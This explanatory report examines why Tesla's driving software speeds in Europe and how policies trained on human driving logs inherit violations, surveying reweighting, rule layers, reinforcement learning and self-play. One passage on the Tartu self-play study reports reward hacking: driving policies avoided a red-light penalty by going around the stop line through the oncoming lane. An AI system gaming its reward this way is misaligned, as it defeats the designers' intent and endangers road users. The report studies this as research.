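To support the request, Tesla analyzed 708 randomly selected moments from its engineering cars in Europe. In each, a function called vision max speed had raised the car's maximum above the detected limit, the car was exceeding that limit, and at least one other vehicle was traveling in the same direction ahead of it or behind. Tesla then excluded moments when the car's speed or the median speed of the surrounding traffic was below 25 kilometers per hour, which left 680. In 668 of these, or 98%, the car drove no faster than the median. In the other 12, it drove slightly faster than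 the median but never faster than the fastest vehicle nearby.

These results show that the car mostly matched the speed of traffic, not that it obeyed the law. If the limit on a street is 50 and the other cars are doing 58, 62 and 65, the median is 62, so a Tesla doing 60 counts as a success. Because Tesla compared the car's speed with that of other vehicles rather than with the true legal limit, the study cannot distinguish a car that corrected a misread sign from one that was speeding along with the traffic.

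Tesla's selection of moments also made good results likely. When only one other vehicle was nearby, its speed was the median, and a car following it in the same lane could not drive faster for long without hitting it. Tesla excluded moments with no other vehicle nearby, when a car might speed toward a pedestrian with no traffic ahead to slow it down.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2026), a road safety organization, called on the European Commission and EU governments to reject both this function, Contextual Max Speed, and Speed Offset, which lets the driver choose a margin above the speed limit. It argued that Speed Offset breaches UN and EU rules. Contextual Max Speed adjusts the car's speed to the flow of traffic, while Speed Offset simply allows the car to exceed the limit (Claims Journal, 2026).

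### Slow streets in Brussels

The Belgian road safety group johanna.be tested Tesla FSD over about 400 kilometers in three days in July 2026, mostly on slow streets, where speeding matters most to pedestrians (Schock, 2026, *Tesla FSD zu schnell in Tempo 30*). The group published the results in September.

*Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026), by the group johanna.be, reports that the car exceeded the limit in 55% of the 30 km/h sections tested in the Brussels region. It averaged 44 km/h in those sections, and more where traffic flowed freely. In 20 km/h residential zones, it drove too fast in 42% of cases. It also repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists on streets where Belgian law forbids it. The group nevertheless found that the car was generally cautious and courteous toward pedestrians and cyclists, and often gave way appropriately.

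Human drivers commonly speed on such streets, so it is reasonable to suspect that the car inherited the habit. But the testers also found an error that has little to do with imitation. In many cases the car correctly recognized the 30 km/h limit and then displayed 50 to the driver. If the software used the displayed figure, it would have treated 44 km/h as within the limit.

The driver-set margin could explain the same speed, since at the time it allowed up to 50% above the limit, or 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. A policy that had learned how people usually drive on wide Brussels streets might also settle at about 44 km/h. The average speed alone is not enough to determine which explanation is right, and more than one may apply.

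Matching the surrounding traffic may have contributed on busy streets, but it explains the results less well because the car went faster where traffic was lighter. The group campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists and chose the streets that concerned it, so its percentages do not describe the car's driving in general. They are still important evidence about those streets, which Tesla's study of 708 moments did not examine separately.

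RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, had examined the system on a much larger scale before approving it. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs on tracks and public roads, and an assessment lasting over 18 months. RDW said that by June 2026, nearly 40,000 Teslas in the Netherlands had driven about 24 million kilometers with the system available and without "any relevant incidents". This record is reassuring about crashes but is weak evidence about speeding, because driving at 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone usually doesn't cause an incident.

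### A smaller margin and a postponed vote

Before the EU vote, Tesla asked to cut the maximum Speed Offset from 50% to 10%, and RDW approved the change in November 2026, according to Afonso (2026) in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. The table shows what the percentages mean on the road.

| Speed limit | Highest speed with a 50% margin | Highest speed with a 10% margin |
|---|---|---|
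| 30 km/h | 45 km/h | 33 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 75 km/h | 55 km/h |
| 70 km/h | 105 km/h | 77 km/h |

The margin also resets to zero each time the driver starts the car, and the other speed functions are off by default, according to *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A driver who wants to speed now has to choose to do so on every trip. Later that month, RDW approved further restrictions, including a requirement that drivers keep their hands on the wheel above 130 km/h, according to San Vicente's *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD* (2026). Tesla also renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe.

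These changes won over some critics. Germany had said it would support approval if Tesla changed the name and limited the margin to 10%. France had been among the most vocal opponents, but its transport minister said on December 4 that France would vote in favor, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). France also asked Tesla to monitor the system more closely on French roads.

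The vote has been delayed more than once. When johanna.be published its results, it expected a decision on October 6. In late November, the Commission postponed the relevant meeting to December 15, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Nearly a dozen countries have already approved the system, but a rejection would cancel those approvals. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the Commission has confirmed Tesla must make further safety changes before it can get EU-wide approval.

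### Is the speeding a setting or a habit?

The driver sets the margin as a percentage, and Tesla lowered the maximum in a software update. If the car's speeding had come entirely from its training clips, changing this setting would have had no effect.

American owners have a different kind of control, a choice of driving profiles from Sloth to Mad Max that Tesla does not offer in Europe. Tessie's *Version 2026.20.10*, a copy of Tesla's release notes, says the system sets its speed based on the chosen profile, the speed limit and the surrounding traffic. A more assertive profile allows a higher maximum speed. Tesla had to decide that a car in Mad Max could go faster than one in Chill, so this part of the behavior is also deliberate.

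Below the maximum speed setting, the car's speed probably depends more on what the system learned. Tesla's driving network could have learned from human drivers to go 40 on a wide, straight street and 25 on a narrow one, regardless of the posted limit. The setting would then limit a learned tendency to drive fast without removing it.

The function that follows traffic is the hardest to classify. It may be a programmed rule that measures the cars nearby, a network that learned to estimate a suitable speed, or a mix of both. Tesla has published the function's results but not enough about how it works to tell which.

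A fairly simple test could separate these influences. A tester could set the margin to zero, switch off the function that follows traffic, and drive along an empty street where the car displays the correct limit. If the car still went too fast, the learned policy would be the most likely cause. The new European defaults create nearly these conditions whenever the car starts. The Brussels test predates them, so repeating it would show how much of the speeding came from the settings.

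It is also uncertain whose driving the car learned from. Besides customers' clips, Tesla also has trained operators who drive manually in Europe to collect high-quality demonstrations, and they have covered nearly two million miles so far. Their driving would counteract a speeding habit learned from commuters if they kept to the speed limits, but it could have taught the car the same habit if they matched the speed of traffic.

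### Red lights and school zones

In October 2025, the American regulator NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of other traffic violations by Teslas using FSD, covering about 2.9 million cars. This is the first stage of a defect investigation and does not mean the agency has found a defect. NHTSA had 58 reports of violations, such as running red lights or driving into oncoming lanes, and at least 80 by December. It has also inquired into speeding in school zones.

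Imitation of human drivers explains some of these violations much better than others. Nearly all drivers stop at a light that has been red for several seconds, so a policy that copied the majority would stop too. A car that drives through one has more likely failed to detect the signal, used the light for another lane, or confused causes in the way de Haan and colleagues describe.

The pattern of the reports partly supports this reading. Several involved the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. Drivers in Joppa presumably don't run red lights far more often than drivers elsewhere, so the intersection's layout or signals are a more likely explanation. In the 2023 test drive, Musk had to intervene when the car seemed to have trouble with a traffic light and almost went through on red.

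Tesla's European tests also included failures at traffic lights. Safety drivers took over in 846 of 34,024 tests (about 2.5%), and Tesla classified none of these takeovers as safety-critical. The cause cannot be inferred from a takeover alone, and drivers may also have intervened when the car waited too long at a green light.

Speeding in a school zone is more ambiguous. Many people do it, so the training clips probably contain examples. But a school-zone limit may apply only at certain hours or while a light is flashing, and a car that misses this condition would speed even if every driver in its training data had slowed down. The driver's chosen profile could also raise the speed. To tell these causes apart, an investigator would need to know what limit the car had detected, which Tesla's logs might show. The car passed 649 of 652 school-zone trials in the European tests, but these used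 trained safety drivers and fixed routes.

### Measuring a policy against imperfect drivers

Before researchers can count the bad habits in a dataset, they have to define a violation precisely enough for a computer to detect it. Sebastian Maierhofer and colleagues did this for German highways in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), translating rules such as keeping a safe distance into logical formulas and checking them against recorded traffic. Researchers can apply such a formula to every vehicle in a dataset, including those whose driving a developer wants a system to imitate.

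The count of violations depends on definitions that the law leaves open, so a percentage means little unless the definition is given with it. A "safe distance" requires assumptions about how hard each car can brake and how quickly its driver reacts. At 108 km/h, a car travels 30 meters before it starts to brake if the driver reacts in one second, and 15 meters if the driver reacts in half a second. Many drivers would break a rule that assumes the slower reaction but satisfy one that assumes the faster. Tesla's figure for stop signs has the same problem.

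Some tests of driving policies build human violations into the scoring. NAVSIM is a public benchmark that compares a policy's planned path with recorded driving scenes. Its second version checks whether the policy causes a collision, leaves the road, drives in the wrong direction or ignores a traffic light. For each check *m*, the benchmark applies a filter:

filter(m) = 1 if m(human) = 0, and otherwise filter(m) = m(policy)

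A score of 0 means the driver broke the rule, and 1 means full marks. If the human driver broke the rule in the recorded scene, the policy gets full marks for that check whatever it does.

The filter is meant to prevent unfair penalties. Suppose a parked van blocks the lane and the human driver crosses into the oncoming lane to get past. Without the filter, a policy that did the same would lose points, while one that kept waiting behind the van would not. The filter also keeps map errors from affecting the policy's score, since such an error could make the human appear to break a rule when they hadn't.

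But the filter excuses a violation whether the human had a good reason or just a bad habit. If the human ran a red light because he was in a hurry, a policy gets full marks whether it runs the light or stops, so the benchmark excuses the violation without rewarding it. The damage is probably small where violations are rare, as with red lights. If the same kind of filter were applied to stop signs, it would switch off the check in 995 of every 1,000 scenes, based on Elluswamy's figure.

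Tesla's study of 708 moments has a similar weakness, because it also uses the behavior of other drivers as the standard. A policy that has inherited a common habit will look good on any test that compares it with people who share the habit. Detecting the habit requires a standard from outside the logs, such as the posted speed limit or a complete stop.

### Is it wrong to drive with the flow?

Some people would not call this speeding a bad habit. A Tesla owner writing for Electrek in July 2026 argued that nobody wants a robot doing exactly 50 in a 50 zone while everyone else is doing 60. A car much slower than the rest invites tailgating and risky overtaking. It also annoys the driver, who may switch the system off and speed anyway. The writer complained that Tesla had replaced a margin he could choose himself with fixed profiles. He wanted more control over the speeding, not simply more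 speed.

The owner's argument is strongest on a highway, where vehicles are separated from pedestrians and a large difference in speed can cause a crash. It also holds when the car has misread the limit. In both cases, a careful driver would take the speed of other vehicles into account.

It is much weaker on a street with a limit of 30 km/h. A car at 44 km/h has about 2.15 times the kinetic energy it has at 30. According to World Health Organization figures cited by johanna.be, a pedestrian hit at 44 km/h is almost six times as likely to die as one hit at 30. A slower car may annoy other drivers, but the pedestrian bears most of the risk from a faster one and has no say in how fast traffic moves.

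Automation also changes the effect of the habit. On a street with one lane in each direction, a car that keeps to 30 also holds the drivers behind it to 30, but it loses this effect if it matches their speed. With enough automated cars matching traffic, each would partly be matching the others. Their speeds could then enter new logs as examples of how people drive on that street.

An Estonian transport official told Reuters that speeding remained a concern, but that the country had approved the system because the driver keeps ultimate responsibility, according to Claims Journal. That argument is reasonable when a driver knowingly selects a margin of 10% and can see the correct limit on the screen. But it is weak for the Brussels streets where the car showed a limit of 50 when the real limit was 30, because a driver who trusted the screen would have seen no reason to slow down.

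## Can bad habits be removed, or passive logs replaced?

A developer can weaken an inherited habit without giving up the logs by changing which clips a policy copies and how much each clip counts. More drastically, it can add rules, reward good outcomes, or replace commuters' recordings with recordings of hired drivers or with simulation. All of these methods require someone to decide what good driving is.

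### Giving full stops more weight

The simplest remedy is to discard the bad examples. Software can measure the car's lowest speed in each stop-sign clip and keep only the clips where that speed is zero. If Elluswamy's figure of 0.5% is right, 5,000 of every million clips show a full stop, and the developer would discard the other 995,000.

Those discarded clips also show useful behavior, such as how drivers gave way to a cyclist at the intersection. The developer could instead keep every clip and give the full stops more weight in the loss. Five of every 1,000 clips show a full stop, so each full stop must count 995/5 = 199 times as much as a rolling stop for full stops to make up half the training signal.

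Even if full stops make up half the training signal, the policy may still not stop fully. If the drivers who roll through slow to 4 miles per hour on average, a policy trained on squared error would settle at 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 miles per hour. To lower that to 0.1 miles per hour, each full stop would have to count 7,761 times as much as a roll. A policy that chooses between "stop" and "roll" and always takes the likelier option is easier to correct, since any weight above 199 makes "stop" the likelier option.

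Such large weights make the result depend on very few drivers. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each clip's weight, measures this. A million clips with full stops weighted 199 times have an effective sample size of 19,900, so they are about as informative as 19,900 equally weighted clips. In a collection of 10,000 clips, only 50 show a full stop. If a faulty sensor recorded one roll as a stop, that error would count as much as 199 correctly recorded rolls. And if 40 of the 50 drivers stopped because someone was crossing, the policy might learn to stop for pedestrians and roll through otherwise.

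Waymo's researchers found that a cloned driving policy can perform worse when it is trained on too small a selection of data. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) ranked recorded driving by how likely an existing planner was to crash or nearly crash in the same situation. Their cloned policy did best when they trained it on the hardest 10%, about 400,000 ten-second segments, rather than on 6.4 million unselected ones. When they used only the hardest 1%, or 40,000 segments, it did significantly worse than with either of the larger sets.

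### Estimating who is skilled

Developers often don't know which demonstrators are good. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, proposed working this out from the demonstrations themselves. Their method assumes that person *i*, choosing among |A| possible actions in situation *s*, picks action *a* with probability:

P(a | s, i) = ρ × π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ)/|A|

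Here π* is the skilled policy the method tries to recover, and ρ (rho) is the person's expertise, between 0 and 1. Someone with ρ = 1 acts exactly as the skilled policy would, and one with ρ = 0 acts at random. Training searches for the policy and expertise values that together make the recorded actions most probable, so erratic demonstrators have less influence.

The researchers tested a version of the method for continuous movements on recordings of six people of varying skill, who had each used a robot arm 50 times to put a square nut on a rod. Across seven combinations of these people's recordings, the method scored 66.4 out of 100 on average, compared with 61.6 for the strongest ordinary imitation method. Both scored 78.0 with all six people's recordings. Discarding all but the two best operators' recordings lowered the scores to 72.7 for the method and 66.0 for the ordinary one.

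The method would fail on a habit that nearly everyone shares, because it treats poor skill as random error. Suppose 199 drivers always roll through stop signs and one always stops. The policy that best fits these recordings is to roll through. With two possible actions, the formula can then give the stopping driver's actions a probability of at most 1/2, which occurs when ρ = 0, so the method would rate the only driver who obeys the law as acting at random.

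It also requires knowing which demonstrations came from the same person. Tesla promises not to link fleet-learning clips to a car, so rating commuters this way would weaken a privacy protection. An employer that hires drivers does not have this problem.

Another approach is to repair faulty demonstrations. Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, score each recorded situation and action by how unusual it is and label the more typical half of the data clean. They then train networks on the clean half to correct the rest. In tests with simulated arms, hands and walking robots, policies trained on the repaired data performed better. The method suits occasional errors, such as a wrong sensor reading. But if most logged drivers roll through a stop sign, the software would probably label the rolls clean and might "repair" a full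 stop into a roll.

### Adding supervision for red lights

Extra supervision can help a policy learn why a driver braked. When a driver stops at a red light, nothing in the training signal for ordinary cloning identifies the light as the reason. *RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), a project at the chipmaker Qualcomm, trained a driving network to also predict whether a relevant traffic light was present, its color, and the location of the stop line. The labels came from perception software that already ran on the recordings, so nobody had to add them by hand.

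The team combined this with reweighting. Hard braking appeared in only about 1.5% of recorded frames and pulling away from a standstill in about 2.8%, so the team gave training examples with strong braking or acceleration up to 15 times the weight of ordinary ones. At that maximum weight, full stops at stop signs would rise from 0.5% to only 7% of the training signal.

| Measure at traffic lights | Plain imitation | With both changes |
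|---|---|---|
| Predicted path crosses the stop line at red | 7.3% | 6.8% |
| Predicted stop at a green light | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| Error in speed at the stop line | 0.816 m/s | 0.712 m/s |

Crossings at red fell by 6.8% in relative terms, while false stops at green rose by more than 20%. The supervision alone produced the same reduction in crossings, so the reweighting may have added little at red lights. The researchers give no margins of error, and they compared predicted paths with recordings instead of letting the policy drive.

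Like NAVSIM's filter, the researchers' measure of red-light crossings does not penalize the policy whenever the human driver also crossed the line. They acknowledge that their method cannot produce behavior missing from the logs, so it can strengthen a rare good habit but not create a new one.

### Setting limits outside the policy

A separate program can check the policy's plan before the car follows it. If the light is red and the planned path crosses the stop line, the program replaces the plan with a stop. Sudhakar and colleagues mention two earlier systems, InterFuser and ReasonNet, in which a network reads the traffic light and passes the result to a rule-based safety controller. Such a controller works no matter how many drivers in the training data ran red lights, and an engineer can read and correct its rules.

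However, a rule cannot correct the information it relies on. A strict speed cap would have done little on the Brussels streets where the Tesla displayed too high a limit, because the cap would have been based on that limit.

Rules also handle exceptions badly. A car forbidden to cross the center line will wait indefinitely behind a parked van. Engineers can add exceptions for parked vans, fallen branches and street sweepers, but enough exceptions would amount to the kind of hand-written driving code that Tesla replaced with a neural network.

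### Rewarding the outcome

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by rewarding outcomes instead of matching recorded actions. Lu and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to combine it with imitation of a large amount of real-world human driving. Their policy practiced in a simulator, where it learned to maximize:

E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ × E[log π(a | s)]

The first term is the expected total reward over a simulated drive. R is the reward at each step, and γ (gamma), a number just below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. The second term is larger when the policy gives a high probability to what the human driver did, and λ (lambda) sets the weight of this term. When the policy reaches a situation that no human recorded, it has little to imitate, so it learns mainly from the reward.

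Lu and colleagues rewarded only safety. If *d* is the distance in meters to the nearest vehicle, the collision part of the reward is min(*d* − 1, 0). A gap of 0.4 meters lowers the reward by 0.6, and a gap of a meter or more has no effect. A similar term penalizes driving near or over the edge of the road. The researchers did not have to describe how to merge politely, since the policy could copy that from the recordings.

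One study combined imitation with reinforcement learning, using more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. On the hardest scenes, the combined method had over 38% fewer collisions and departures from the road than imitation alone. It also did better than reinforcement learning alone, which produced more swerving and abrupt acceleration.

This reward makes the policy safer but no more likely to obey traffic laws. For example, it doesn't penalize a rolling stop at an empty intersection, because no car is within a meter. The imitation term even rewards the rolling stop if the human made one.

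The developer can add a penalty, *c*, for every roll, but the penalty has to overcome the imitation term. Treat each stop sign as a single choice between stopping and rolling, and suppose 99.5% of the recorded drivers rolled. Maximizing the formula then gives these results:

| Penalty for rolling | How often the policy rolls |
|---|---|
| None | 99.5% |
| c = λ | 93% |
| c = 10λ | 10% |
| c = 100λ | 1% |

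A weak penalty hardly changes the habit. A strong one removes most of it, but only for the behavior that somebody thought to penalize.

### Practice with 30 minutes of human driving

By 2026, researchers had reversed the proportions, using much simulated practice and very little imitation. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) first trained a simple policy, the anchor, to imitate a small sample of Waymo's public driving data. A new policy then learned by self-play, practicing in traffic made up of copies of itself. It gained a point for reaching its destination and lost one for a collision or for leaving the road. It also received a penalty whenever its choices differed from those the anchor would have made.

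This practice amounted to about 63 years of simulated driving, and a full training run took 15 hours on a single consumer graphics processor. The researchers then tested the policy among recorded human traffic and counted the collisions it caused. For comparison, they trained a leading imitation method on samples of different sizes.

| Human driving used | Imitation: at-fault collisions | Self-play: at-fault collisions |
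|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 2.1% |
| 10 minutes | 25.0% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| 3 hours | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| 30 hours | 3.3% | 0.8% |
| 52 days | 1.6% | Not tested |

A policy trained through self-play with 30 minutes of human driving had fewer than half as many collisions as one trained by imitation on 52 days of driving. Results with 30 minutes and 30 hours differed too little to show that more data helped. The recorded vehicles could not react to the policy, which makes the test somewhat artificial. The simulated scenes also took their maps, starting positions and destinations from Waymo's recordings, so the method used more than 30 minutes of recorded information.

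The sample is small enough that one person can watch all of it in half an hour and check it for bad habits. A developer could hire a driver who stops fully at every stop sign, confirm this in the recording and use the recording as the anchor. If the driver rolled through stop signs instead, the penalty for departing from the anchor would push the new policy toward rolling, and the simple reward would not counteract that.

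### Hired drivers and open datasets

Hiring drivers is the most direct replacement for passive logs, and carmakers already do it. In Tesla's European program, which it calls "Golden Manual" data collection, trained operators have driven 1,953,566 miles by hand, including 201,507 in Germany and 182,600 in the United Kingdom. If they averaged 30 miles per hour and were paid $40 an hour, the driving took about 65,000 hours and cost about $2.6 million in wages, which a large carmaker can easily afford.

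Tesla can tell these operators to obey every sign, but one who has rolled through stop signs for 20 years may keep doing it unless someone checks the recordings.

Open datasets let developers train without recording anyone themselves. NVIDIA's *Which AV training datasets include driving footage from more than 20 countries* (2026) describes 310,895 twenty-second clips, totaling 1,727 hours, from 25 countries and more than 2,500 cities. Ten people working full time could watch all of it and mark every rolling stop in a little over four weeks, which would be impossible with the recordings from a large customer fleet.

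A dataset can be open without the consent of the people recorded in it. In that description, NVIDIA does not explain who drove the cars, what they agreed to, or how it handled the people filmed on the street. The training dataset for Alpamayo, NVIDIA's own driving model, contains 80,000 hours of video, 46 times the open dataset's 1,727 hours. NVIDIA apparently saw value in using much more data.

### Learning without human driving

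Self-play can also work without human demonstrations. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple in which up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians shared a small artificial road network. One neural network controlled all of them, but each had its own mix of rewards. Some were therefore cautious while others ran red lights, and the neural network had to learn to cope with both.

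The network was trained on 1.6 billion kilometers of driving practice in under ten days, on one machine with eight processors. The researchers estimate that this cost less than $5 per million kilometers, or under $8,000 in total. The resulting policy beat the best specialized systems on three benchmarks, two of them based on recorded real-world driving. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes from Waymo's data, and the researchers judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault.

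This policy could not inherit habits from human drivers because its training included no human driving. But the researchers had to specify the behavior they wanted. They rewarded reaching the destination and staying centered in the lane, and penalized collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and harsh acceleration.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the work at the University of Tartu in Estonia, and shows what can happen when an item is missing from that list. The researchers trained policies on a map of their city for eventual use in a real car. The map did not distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs, so they set no penalty for driving past either. They also gave a small reward for moving at 2.5 meters per second or faster.

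The policies often failed to stop at stop signs in a separate driving simulator. In 62% of the 117 violations the researchers watched, the car had nobody to give way to. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle but in the wrong place, and in the remaining 14% it did not stop and created a dangerous situation. Removing people from the training data therefore does not by itself remove the habit of rolling through stop signs, since policies trained without human driving data developed something very like it, apparently because their reward did not encourage stopping at an empty intersection.

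A penalty can also be too narrow. The Tartu policies lost points for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lanes entering the intersection. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers examined, the car went around the line by driving in the oncoming lane. This is called reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the designers did not intend. Most of the other violations came from a difference in definitions, because the test simulator also counted cars that had already crossed the line but not fully entered the intersection when the light turned red.

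The Tartu networks were about a tenth the size of Apple's and scored much lower overall, so their failures do not show that self-play must produce such behavior. Apple's policy ran very few red lights, although Sisask and colleagues believe the two projects used similar rewards for traffic lights.

Experts disagree about the right penalties. According to Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, the CARLA benchmark penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while the nuPlan benchmark doesn't penalize it at all and strongly rewards progress. A developer who cared only about the nuPlan score would have no reason to penalize running a red light.

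In behavior cloning, the recorded drivers set the standard by default, while in reinforcement learning a few engineers decide how much delay to accept to avoid a small risk to a pedestrian. Elluswamy considers this kind of trade-off too hard to write down, and the engineers may choose badly, as Tesla's programmed rolling stop showed. But a regulator can read the engineers' list of penalties and ask for a change, which is much harder to do with a million driving clips.

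Cars that practice only with each other in self-play may also settle on conventions that people do not share. Cornelisse and colleagues warn that a policy rewarded only for arriving safely may drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. In their tests, cars trained by self-play without human data sometimes squeezed through narrow gaps where cars trained with an anchor waited. *SPACeR* (2025) addresses the same problem by using a large model of human driving to reward human-like behavior, so the training again relies on recorded drivers.

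Apple's policy also received the positions of nearby road users directly, whereas a real car has to work them out from its sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) begins to close this gap with a policy that drives from camera images. The policy learned from a self-play teacher without copying any human's path, and it ranked first on its benchmark, though it completed only about half of its routes on average. This method no longer needs the commuter's steering, but it still uses recordings of bystanders, whose movements the simulated pedestrians and cyclists replayed during training.

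The planner in *TerraZero* (2026) learned from real street maps with no human demonstrations. *TerraTransfer* (2026) uses the same simulator to train a teacher for end-to-end driving. Its software also places the pedestrians and chooses the destinations, so real maps are the only part of the teacher's training that comes from recorded driving data.

### How much passive data is still needed?

The imitation results from Cornelisse and colleagues give a rough idea of how quickly the benefit of more data shrinks. Increasing the driving data from 10 minutes to 30 hours, 180 times as much, cut the at-fault collision rate from 25.0% to 3.3%. Increasing it from 30 hours to 52 days, 42 times as much, only halved the rate. If every further halving also took 42 times as much data, reaching 0.2% would require about 10,000 years of driving.

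Tesla's fleet would need only about three weeks to produce that much data at the rate Elluswamy claimed, so the amount required may not rule out relying on imitation. The estimate is very rough because it extrapolates from two points in one dataset. It also ignores how the data are selected. Waymo's cloned policy did better when trained on 400,000 hard segments than on 6.4 million ordinary ones, and Sudhakar and colleagues matched or beat plain imitation on most measures with 25% fewer recordings.

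When Waymo had completed about 22 million driverless miles, the newsletter Understanding AI argued that just observing customers would give Tesla little advantage. One reason was covariate shift. Good drivers make few mistakes, so recordings of them contain few examples of how to recover from one. Corrections help, but a nervous Tesla owner may switch the software off before a construction site, and Tesla then learns nothing about how the software would have handled it.

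Customers' takeovers also become harder to interpret as the software improves. Suppose drivers take over once every 10 miles for reasons unrelated to safety, such as needing a bathroom. If the software makes one mistake per mile, about 90% of takeovers are caused by mistakes. If it makes one per 1,000 miles, only about 1% are. Waymo's professional safety drivers write down why they took over, which avoids much of this confusion.

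This is a good reason not to use every takeover as a training example, but a company with a large fleet can tolerate many false alarms. Tesla, for instance, can keep only the takeovers with hard braking and still have many useful examples.

BMW argues that test fleets miss rare events. This is the best argument for passive logging, and Tesla's figures support it. From January to October 2025, customers in Europe driving manually in cars with active safety features had 2,229 major collisions in about 7.8 billion miles, or one every 3.5 million miles. At that rate, the hired drivers would have had about 0.6 major collisions in their 1.95 million miles, and they had none. No reasonable hiring program could record as many collisions as Tesla's customers did.

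However, recorded collisions are useful mainly for testing and simulation, not for imitation. Simulation can also produce rare events directly, and GM's *Training driving AI at 50,000× real time* describes combining it with reinforcement learning for this purpose. But engineers may not think to simulate an event they have never seen, whereas a customer's car may record one by chance.

A large fleet is therefore most useful for finding unusual events and for teaching a car to recognize what is around it. There is less reason to copy millions of commuters' ordinary steering and braking, because a much smaller amount of commissioned driving may be enough. Under the European necessity test, needing fleet video of rare collisions would not by itself justify copying how people drive to work.

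### Would asking permission skew the sample?

If only some drivers agree to share their recordings, they may differ from those who refuse. Suppose 200 of 1,000 drivers are unusually careful. If 80% of the careful drivers agree and 40% of the others do, the company gets recordings from 160 careful drivers and 320 others. Careful drivers then make up 33% of the sample, compared with 20% of all the drivers.

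If careful drivers were more willing to share their recordings, the data would be better for imitation but a problem for a simulator that has to reproduce reckless drivers. The opposite bias is also possible, for example if technology enthusiasts were more willing to share and also drove faster. In either case, strangers' cars would still appear in the recordings.

Tesla's figures show that drivers' choices can change what a fleet records. In North America in 2025, 63% of the miles driven with FSD (Supervised) were on highways, compared with 46% of the miles that owners of cars with active safety features drove manually. Local streets made up 4% of the FSD miles and 11% of the manual miles. Tesla warns that such choices may distort its safety comparisons. These figures cover when people use the software, not whether they share data, so they are only indirect evidence about consent. If virtually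 all customers agreed to shadow mode, as Tesla claims, there would be little room for bias in that program.

A carmaker could measure the effect by comparing how often the two groups brake hard per 1,000 miles, using group totals instead of individual records. In the example of 1,000 owners, counting each clip from the less careful group twice would restore the original proportions. This reweighting cannot help if everyone in a group refuses, but the carmaker could pay some of them to record their driving, or hire other drivers to cover the streets where that group lives.
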